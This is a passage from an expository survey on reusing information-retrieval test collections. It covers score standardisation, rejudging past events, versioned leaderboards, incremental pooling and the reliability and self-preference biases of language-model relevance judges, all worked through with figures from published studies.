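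Teams knew the progress queries in advance but had no official judgments to train on. Old and new runs could be scored with the same labels. The drawbacks are the wait and the small number of queries. If the difference between two systems has a standard deviation of 0.10 across queries, a gain measured on ten queries has a standard error of 0.032 and would have to exceed about 0.07 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

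### Score standardisation

When old systems can't be rerun, a statistical adjustment may help. Webber, Moffat and Zobel proposed one in their 2008 paper *Score Standardization for Inter-Collection Comparison of Retrieval Systems*. It measures how far a system is above or below a group of reference systems on each topic or event:

$$z_{es}=\frac{x_{es}-\mu_e}{\sigma_e}$$

Here $x_{es}$ is the score of system *s* on event *e*, and $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference systems' scores on that event. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ then converts *z* to a value between 0 and 1, and the system's final score is the average over all *m* events:

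$$\bar{s}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Phi(z_{es})$$

For example, suppose each round has one event:

| | System's score | Reference mean | Standard deviation | *z* | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Round 2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 0.40 |

The score of 0.45 was above average on a hard event, and the score of 0.60 was slightly below average on an easy one. Standardisation also stops events with widely spread scores from dominating the average.

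The method works best when the same reference systems take part in both rounds. If each round's own participants serve as the reference, an average system always scores about 0.50, even if the whole field has improved. A system's score can also change because different teams take part. Suppose a system scores 0.55 on an event where the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.10, which gives a standardised score of 0.93. If the weaker teams leave and the mean rises to 0.50 with the same standard deviation, the same system's standardised score drops to 0.69.

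Standardisation can't correct for missing judgments either. If a run's raw score is too low because assessors never judged its best documents, its standardised score is too low as well.

### CrisisFACTS judges its old events again

CrisisFACTS, the successor to Incident Streams, asks systems to produce a daily list of important facts about a disaster from social media and news. Its first year covered eight events (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023). Assessors drew up a list of facts and then matched the systems' output to it, so a system would get no credit for useful information that was not on the list.

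*CrisisFACTS 2023*, by Buntain, Horne and colleagues, explains how the organisers changed the method for the second year. They pooled the top 32 facts from each run for each day of an event and merged near-duplicates automatically. Assessors then marked facts as useful, poor, redundant or out of date. Because scores from the two years were no longer comparable, assessors rejudged the 2022 events with the new method, and the organisers asked the 2023 teams to run their systems on both sets of events.

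This design can show whether the 2023 systems found the new events harder than the old ones. It can't show whether systems had improved since 2022 unless the 2022 runs go through the new judging too. The published run scores don't settle either question, because they cover only the new events. (The paper's text counts seven new events, but its tables list ten.)

Scores varied widely between the new events, so the choice of events could matter a lot. One measure, which the organisers call redundancy, is much like precision because it is the average value of the pooled facts that match a run's output. On this measure, the leading runs from all the teams averaged 0.10 over the days of one event and 0.47 over the days of another.

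The number of assessors may explain part of the gap. Each fact received the most favourable label any assessor gave it, and the higher-scoring event had five assessors, compared with two for the other. But other events with two assessors averaged up to 0.36, so the events themselves probably differed a lot. The assessors also varied, with one marking 27 percent of labelled passages as useful and another 61 percent, although they mostly worked on different events.

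For continuity, the organisers kept an automatic evaluation from 2022 that compares each run's output with a reference summary. Its rankings of the 18 runs agreed only moderately with the assessors' ranking. With BERTScore, which compares the meaning of texts, tau was about 0.6, so roughly one pair of runs in five was ordered differently. With ROUGE, which counts shared word sequences, tau was only 0.22 when Wikipedia summaries were the reference. Using the same automatic measure every year makes the scores consistent, but the scores may not reflect what assessors value.

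### Combining several years in one test set

Organisers can also merge the queries from several rounds and run every system on all of them. Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues (2025), in *NeuCLIRBench*, did this with three years of a TREC track on searching Chinese, Persian and Russian news. The collection has about 150 queries per language and 250,128 judgments, but the pool depth varies:

| Query numbers | Deeper pooling | Shallower pooling |
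|---|---|---|
| 0–199 | Top 50 from ordinary runs | Top 25 from baseline runs |
| 200–299 | Top 50 from each team's three preferred runs | Top 20 from its other runs |
| 300–399 | Top 100 from each team's nine preferred runs | Top 50 from its other runs |

Every contributing run had at least its top 20 documents judged, and the main measure is nDCG@20, so the unequal judging depths leave no unjudged documents in the scored part of those runs. A new system's top 20 may include unjudged documents, so Lawrie and colleagues publish the share of judged documents in each system's top 20 and ask other researchers to do the same.

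For most of the systems they tested, assessors had judged more than 90 percent of the top 20 results, which supports reusing the collection. One exception was RepLlama, a search model built on a language model. Its nDCG@20 on Persian was only 0.110, but assessors had judged just 31 percent of its top 20. The system may well be poor at Persian, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how poor it is.

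The share of judged documents matters even more when two systems have similar scores. On the English task, JinaV3 scored 0.398 with 94 percent of its top 20 documents judged, and PLAID-X scored 0.388 with 77 percent. A few relevant documents among PLAID-X's unjudged results could reverse the order.

### Leaderboards with version numbers

Language models now often do the judging, and developers regularly withdraw old models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) sets out a policy for handling the withdrawal of judge models. The M-GATE leaderboard, from the language services company RWS, tests how well models handle 30 languages. In one of its tasks, a model translates English sentences into another language and back, and three smaller models from different companies judge how much of the meaning survived.

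RWS stores all the translations, so new judges can score old systems' output without rerunning the systems. If rescoring everything is not feasible, the new judges score a sample to estimate how much stricter or more lenient they are than the old ones. Each score is labeled with the version of the judging panel that produced it, and earlier scores stay available. Each leaderboard version uses scores from only one panel version.

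Full rescoring is safer than correcting scores based on a sample. If the new judges are 0.2 points stricter towards every model, adding 0.2 restores the old scale. If they are stricter only towards certain models, applying the same correction to every model leaves those models too low. Burkert and colleagues have not yet reported a change of panel, so we can't yet say how well the policy works.

The leaderboard also labels the version of its test subset. The headline results use the 50 hardest of 100 sentences, ranked by the average scores of four strong models. Those models scored between 4.33 and 4.51 out of 5 on all 100 sentences, but between 3.96 and 4.22 on the hard ones. Someone comparing a full-set score with a hard-subset score could easily mistake the difference for a decline.

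M-GATE doesn't pool its items, and the judges score every translation. A pooled leaderboard needs the same version numbers, but it also has to report which items lack judgments.

### What to report with each score

A results table should give the version of the judgments, the events, the pool depth, the share of unjudged items and whether the run contributed to the pool. An invented example shows how these details change the reading of a 0.45 and a 0.60:

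| | Old system, round 1 | New system, round 2 | Old system, rerun for round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Judgment version | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Events | 7 original | 12 new | 12 new |
| Pool depth | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Unjudged in top 10 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Contributed to pool | Yes | Yes | No |

The judgment version should change whenever the labels, the assessors or their instructions change. The events should be listed by name as well as counted, since two sets of 12 disasters can be very different. The reported pool depth should be the depth that assessors finished, which can be less than planned.

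For a search system, the share of unjudged items should be calculated over the same ranks as the measure, such as the top 10 for nDCG@10. For a classifier scored only on judged tweets, the share of its positive labels that fall on unjudged tweets is more useful, because those labels could include both true and false positives that the score misses.

TREC-COVID's results tables show whether each run contributed to the pool. Most of the runs in the top-five lists for automatic and feedback systems contributed, including all ten in the last two rounds. Roberts and colleagues attribute this partly to the advantage of having a run's top results judged and partly to teams choosing their best run for the pool.

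In the invented example, the gain appears to be 0.15 based on the first two columns, but only 0.03 after the rerun. The real gain could be even smaller because 8 percent of the old system's top results are unjudged.

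## Filling the gaps with new human or model judgments

Scoring rules can only estimate the relevance of an unjudged item. A person or a model has to read the item to judge it. Language models have made this judging cheap enough to repeat whenever a new system arrives, but they make mistakes, some of which favour particular kinds of system.

### Judging only what a new system adds

A test set can grow one system at a time:

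1. The new system runs on the same queries and returns its top *k* items for each.
2. The organisers set aside the items that already have a judgment for that query.
3. An assessor judges the rest.
4. The organisers rescore every run, old and new, with the enlarged set of judgments.

In the earthquake example, assessors had judged seven of the eight tweets and found four relevant. If a fourth run returns H, A, D and G, only H needs a judgment. The old runs need rescoring too, because if H is relevant, there are five known relevant tweets and run 3's recall drops from 0.75 to 0.60.

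The number of judgments that a new system requires is

$$\Delta C=\sum_{q}\left|R_{\text{new}}(q)\setminus P(q)\right|$$

where $R_{\text{new}}(q)$ is its top *k* for query *q* and $P(q)$ is the set of items already judged. For *N* systems the total is the size of the combined pools:

$$C=\sum_{q}\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{N}R_i(q)\right|$$

Judging the top *k* documents from each of *N* systems separately would take *N* × *k* judgments per query. Nelson and colleagues pooled the top 100 documents from 11 systems on four collections and needed 650,421 judgments instead of 1,907,400, which is 66 percent fewer.

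Even so, human assessors can seldom keep up. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes that a typical TREC track needs about six contractors for two to four weeks, whom NIST has to train and monitor. At thirty seconds a judgment, the average system in Nelson's experiment added about 14 hours of reading on TREC-COVID and 190 hours on a collection of financial questions. Even 14 hours can be hard to staff, because new systems appear all year round, when the original assessors have moved on and new ones may apply different standards. More than twenty years passed before TREC-8 was re-judged.

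Nelson and colleagues also used the method at JPMorganChase to choose a search system for answering questions about financial news. They began with five configurations and had 62 within four weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 766,350 judgments for about $800, roughly a tenth of a cent each. One person would need about three years to make the same judgments.

Benchmarks can still count unjudged items as wrong even when models do most of the judging. In *MIPR*, the product-search benchmark, models made most of the labels, but a product outside the pool still scores zero. The deeper pools raised the average nDCG@10 of the ten contributing models by 3.02 points and lowered their recall of the best products by 1.45 points. Tau between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.911 to 1.000 depending on the measure, so at most two of the 45 pairs of models swapped places on any measure. However, all ten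 models had contributed to the pool. The team behind an eleventh model would have to get any products it retrieved from outside the pool labelled or accept zeros for them.

### Eleven retrievers and one model judge

The 11 systems in Nelson's main experiment were five embedding models, which represent text as numbers, the same five combined with keyword search, and BM25, a standard keyword method, on its own. GPT-4.1 read one document at a time and graded it 0, 1 or 2. All four collections also had human labels:

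| | FiQA | TREC-COVID | Natural Questions | FinRAGBench-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 648 | 50 | 500 | 536 |
| Human labels per query | 2.6 | 1,327 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Swaps when one family is left out | 8 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest loss in nDCG@10 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Random orders with a reversal | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Rho with the human ranking, nDCG@10 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
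| Pairs in the same order as under human labels | 49 of 55 | 43 of 55 | 50 of 55 | 49 of 55 |

To measure pool bias, Nelson and colleagues applied the leave-out test to one family of systems at a time (an embedding model with its combined version, or BM25). This caused 19 swaps between pairs of systems, and judging the left-out documents removed all of them.

That result is true almost by definition, because the test treated the order under GPT-4.1's labels for the full pool as correct, and judging the missing documents restores exactly those labels. The test shows that incremental judging stops late systems from losing credit for being late, but not whether biomedical experts would agree with the labels.

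The test that adds systems in 500 random orders also measures consistency. New judgments can't reverse how two systems rank on a single query, but they can reverse how they rank on average. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, more than half of the random orders produced a reversal. Nearly all of these reversals involved one pair of systems whose final scores differed by 0.000014, and the rest also involved near-ties.

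Agreement with human judgments was weakest on TREC-COVID, the only one of the four collections where people judged many documents per query. The other three have between one and three human labels per query, so a high correlation there means agreement with a very incomplete set of judgments.

Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to noise in the human rankings. They resampled the queries 10,000 times and called a pair uncertain if its order under the human labels reversed in more than 5 percent of the samples. By their count, 20 of 27 disagreements on nDCG@10 involved such pairs, though their table implies 29 disagreements. The human labels are too uncertain to establish whether GPT-4.1 ordered those 20 pairs correctly.

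They also describe GPT-4.1's leniency as roughly uniform across systems, which would leave the ranking intact, but some systems' scores changed much more than others. Switching from human labels to GPT-4.1's raised BM25's nDCG@10 on Natural Questions by 46 percent, compared with an average of 17 percent. On TREC-COVID, one embedding model lost 17.5 percent and another gained 8.5 percent, enough to reorder systems with similar scores.

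A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, relabelled the whole TREC-COVID pool. It disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 27 percent of the documents, but the two models' rankings by nDCG@10 had a rho of 0.89, well above the 0.69 between GPT-4.1 and the experts. Two model judges can evidently make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Completing old benchmarks by debate

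In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a debate between two copies of Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model, to fill gaps in existing benchmarks. One copy starts from the position that a passage is relevant to the query, and the other that it isn't. Both see the query's known answers. Each criticises the other's argument, quotes evidence from the passage and gives a label. If they agree, that label stands. If they still disagree after two rounds, three crowd workers read the arguments and vote.

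The researchers compared this with other methods on 700 passages that experts had labelled:

| Method | Irrelevant passages labelled correctly | Relevant passages labelled correctly | Average | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 0% |
| One model, uncertain cases sent to people | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| Debate | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Three crowd workers | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 100% |

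The accuracy figures for the model methods exclude the cases sent to people. A single model marked half of the irrelevant passages as relevant. Sending its least confident cases to people helped, but matching the debate required sending half of all cases.

Ban and colleagues then applied the debate to seven search benchmarks with 3,657 queries. They pooled the top ten passages from 25 retrieval systems, used a simpler model to discard obviously irrelevant passages, and had the two debaters judge the remaining 116,622. The debaters agreed on all but 4,056, and the human votes on those cost about $506. The process added 29,824 relevant passages to the benchmarks' original 6,976.

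On average, 17.1 percent of the passages in a system's top ten were relevant but unlabeled. The share ranged from 6.5 percent for Contriever, an older embedding model, to 22.3 percent for BM25 with queries expanded by a language model. After the gaps were filled, 20 of the 25 systems changed rank.

The systems with the most missing labels did not always gain the most. Plain BM25 was missing 14.6 percent of its labels, which is below average, yet the share of queries for which it found at least one relevant passage rose by 23 percentage points. Arctic, a newer embedding model, was missing 20.8 percent and gained only 11 points. Arctic had already found a relevant passage for 76 percent of queries, so it had less room to improve.

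The debaters wrongly accepted about 8 percent of irrelevant passages in the test, and most pooled passages are irrelevant. If that rate holds for the whole pool, roughly 7,000 of the 29,824 new labels (about a quarter) are false, despite the average accuracy of 95.2 percent. The new ranking may still be better than the old one, since the old labels missed most of the relevant passages, but this many errors could affect close comparisons.

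Ban and colleagues have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the debaters. They gave the retrieved passages to another language model, which answered the queries, and checked how often successful retrieval went with a correct answer and failed retrieval with a wrong one. The match rose from 70 percent of queries with the old labels to 84 percent with the new ones. (GPT-4o, not a person, decided which answers were correct.)

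### People at the top of the list, a model below

Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, divide a new pool by rank. People judge the top three documents from each run, and a model judges those at ranks 4 to 10. A model first reads the human-judged documents for the topic and writes a short description of what counts as relevant. The judging model then applies this description to each new document.

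They tested the method on the 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks and on TREC-8, using a small Llama model with eight billion parameters. The question was whether the hybrid labels would identify the same significant differences between runs as the full human labels. They measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

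| Labels used | 2019 | 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for the top three only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Plus a model without guidance | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Plus a model with a description based on the relevant documents | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Adding labels from the unguided model was worse than leaving the documents unjudged. With guidance, the model improved the two passage collections but still made TREC-8, whose documents are much longer, slightly worse. A larger model might do better there, but these results show that more labels don't always improve a test set.

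Having people judge each run's top three results worked much better than spreading about the same effort over a random 10 percent of the pool, where human labels alone scored 0.49, 0.47 and 0.59. But people judged the top three of every run in this comparison, and they would not have done so for a system that arrives later.

### Bias towards similar systems

When a judge model and a search system use the same language model to assess relevance, the judge will tend to rate the system's results as relevant even when they aren't.

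*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes a run that a University of Waterloo team deliberately built from a language model's grades for TREC 2024. The team pooled the results of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade the passages as a judge would, and submitted them in order of grade. The run ranked 5th when graded by UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade passages, and 28th when graded by human assessors.

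They also simulated what would happen if every participant did something similar, by reordering all the submitted runs with UMBRELA's own labels. Twelve runs then had nDCG scores above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels. Among the top five runs, tau between the two rankings was −0.40.

The bias also appears when nobody is trying to exploit the judge. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared rankers built on language models with perfect rankings degraded step by step. Clarke and Dietz quote that paper's finding of "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers". *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used re-rankers, which reorder a search system's first results, as judges. Each judge rated its own ranking highest, then those of models from the same family, then the rest.

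Nelson's results allow a rough check, because OpenAI made both the judge, GPT-4.1, and one of the five embedding models. Under GPT-4.1's labels, that model's nDCG@10 rose by 76 percent on FinRAGBench-V, a collection of financial documents, compared with an average of 43 percent. On FiQA it rose by 37 percent, compared with an average of 51 percent, and on the other two collections its rise was close to the average. So GPT-4.1 did not consistently favour the OpenAI system. But coming from the same company is a weak form of similarity, and none of the 11 systems used a re-ranker, the type for which the evidence of bias is strongest.

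This objection is harder to rule out for the debate study. The three systems with the most newly found relevant passages all used a language model to rewrite the query. They may have found more relevant passages, or the debaters may have too readily labeled passages relevant when they resembled an answer written by a language model. The check against 700 expert labels can't separate these explanations, because Ban and colleagues report accuracy for all systems combined.

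Soboroff argues more generally that no system can score higher than the judge that labeled the test set, because the judge's own answers would get a perfect score. A search system that is better than the judge will disagree with some of the labels and lose points each time. A model released next year could therefore look worse than the one that made the labels. Human labels limit scores in the same way, but search systems exist to serve people, so matching human judgment is a sensible goal.

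He allows an exception for judges that have information the competing systems lack, such as human judgments on the same topics. The newer methods mostly fit this description. Ban's debaters are given the known answers, and Otero and Parapar's model works from human-judged documents. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) goes further and trains a separate classifier for each topic on one assessor's labels. These classifiers outperformed prompted models, and because nobody else has them, a competitor can't use the same judge as a ranker. GPT-4.1 had no such advantage in Nelson's experiment. It was probably far enough ahead of the embedding models that the ceiling didn't matter, but the ceiling might matter for a system that ranks its results with a strong language model.

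### Agreement at the top of the table

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reported a tau of 0.89 between UMBRELA's ranking of the TREC 2024 runs and the ranking based on human judgments. It concluded that model judgments could replace human ones for comparing runs.

Clarke and Dietz looked separately at the best runs, which are the ones that matter when someone claims a new state of the art. Among the top 20 by human judgment, tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings was only 0.51, so the two ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. The top run by human judgment ranked sixth under UMBRELA, and UMBRELA's top run ranked fifth by human judgment.

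Some of this drop is unavoidable because the top runs have similar scores and people had judged only 27 of the 301 queries. A second group of human assessors might also have reordered the top 20, and without that comparison it's hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the model. The 2024 study also favors UMBRELA's judgments over those of the NIST assessors in some cases, though it concludes that the assessors were generally stricter.

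On other benchmarks, model and human labels agree better on the top systems. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, had GPT-3.5 relabel the whole pool of a conversational search benchmark. The ten best runs by nDCG@5 were in the same order under its labels as under the human ones. In Nelson's experiment, GPT-4.1's labels gave the same best system as the human labels on all four measures for FiQA. Where the two sets of labels gave different best systems on TREC-COVID or Natural Questions, the top two were nearly tied.

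Whether model judgments are good enough also depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search benchmark in a specialised field, found them usable for ranking systems by nDCG@10 or mean reciprocal rank, but inadequate for precision or recall at 10.

### Mixing human and model labels

When a model fills the gaps in an old test set's human labels, different judges score the old and new systems. If the model is more lenient than the human assessors were, new systems gain an advantage, which is the reverse of the usual pool bias.

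Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested this with 28 runs on the conversational benchmark. They replaced the human labels for passages that only one run had found with labels from GPT-3.5, then checked how far that run moved from its place in the human ranking. The run moved further when more of its top ten passages had lost their human labels. GPT-3.5 tended to grade higher than the assessors, so a run with many gaps received more of these higher grades.

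A version of Llama 3 that had seen no examples did not show the pattern. Runs stayed close to their original places however many labels were missing. The researchers attribute this to better agreement with human labels, but the version that agreed better was one they had trained on such labels. The version without this training agreed with people much less than GPT-3.5 did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.13, against 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so it is unclear why it kept the runs closer to their original places.

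Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) had earlier reported a result that looked more encouraging, in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*. They kept only 10 percent of the judgments and used a model to restore the rest. Tau with the original ranking averaged 0.92 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for a smaller model. But they had removed relevant documents at random, so their test, like the early tests of bpref and inferred AP, did not measure pool bias.

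Otero and Parapar argue that in hybrid pooling, human judgments at the top of each run protect against bias, and this is probably true for the runs that contributed to the pool. Once the pool is closed, a later system with unusual results would have less of this protection, because the model alone would judge many of its top results.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues recommend having the model relabel the entire pool, so that its leniency affects every run. Nelson's method does this from the start. The human labels then no longer determine the scores, but organisers can still use them to check the model. If the model labels a sample of the human-judged items, organisers can see how much more lenient it is than the human judges, and for which systems. Soboroff suggests a similar check, in which people judge a sample of the model's labels to estimate its error rate.

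### When the pool consists of facts

Systems that write answers instead of returning documents need a different kind of answer key. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the one used at TREC 2024. People or a model read the pooled passages judged relevant to a query and list the facts a good answer should contain, marking some as vital. The main score is the share of vital facts an answer fully states.

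As in CrisisFACTS, a fact that isn't on the list earns no credit. Suppose the list has ten vital facts. Answer A includes six of them and scores 0.60. Answer B includes four, plus three equally important facts from a document that no earlier system found, and scores 0.40. If the organisers add those three facts to the list, A's score drops to 0.46 (6/13) and B's rises to 0.54 (7/13).

Adding facts is also more work than adding documents. One judgment of a document applies to every run that returned it, but someone has to check every stored answer for each new fact, because older systems may have stated it too. If a query has 45 stored answers, three new facts require 135 checks.

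Human assessors at TREC needed about 2.5 hours per topic to write a list of facts from scratch, or one hour to correct a model's draft. They covered only 56 of the 301 topics and at most two runs per team in each task. The fully automatic ranking of the runs agreed with theirs at a tau of 0.89 on the 36 topics where they had corrected a draft, but only 0.73 on the 20 where they had written the list themselves. The smaller number of topics explains part of the gap, since tau also fell to 0.83 on a subset of 20 topics with corrected drafts. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may also have influenced the assessors.

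The rankings agreed much less on individual topics. With corrected drafts, the average tau per topic was 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when the model used the human-corrected list and only had to find the facts in the answers. This suggests that human time is better spent deciding which facts belong on the list than checking answers against it.

Fact lists written by people are also harder for a competing system to reproduce, but they are rare. Dietz and colleagues looked for public benchmarks of generated answers whose facts people had written without a model's help, and found only one, a pilot task from TREC 2024.
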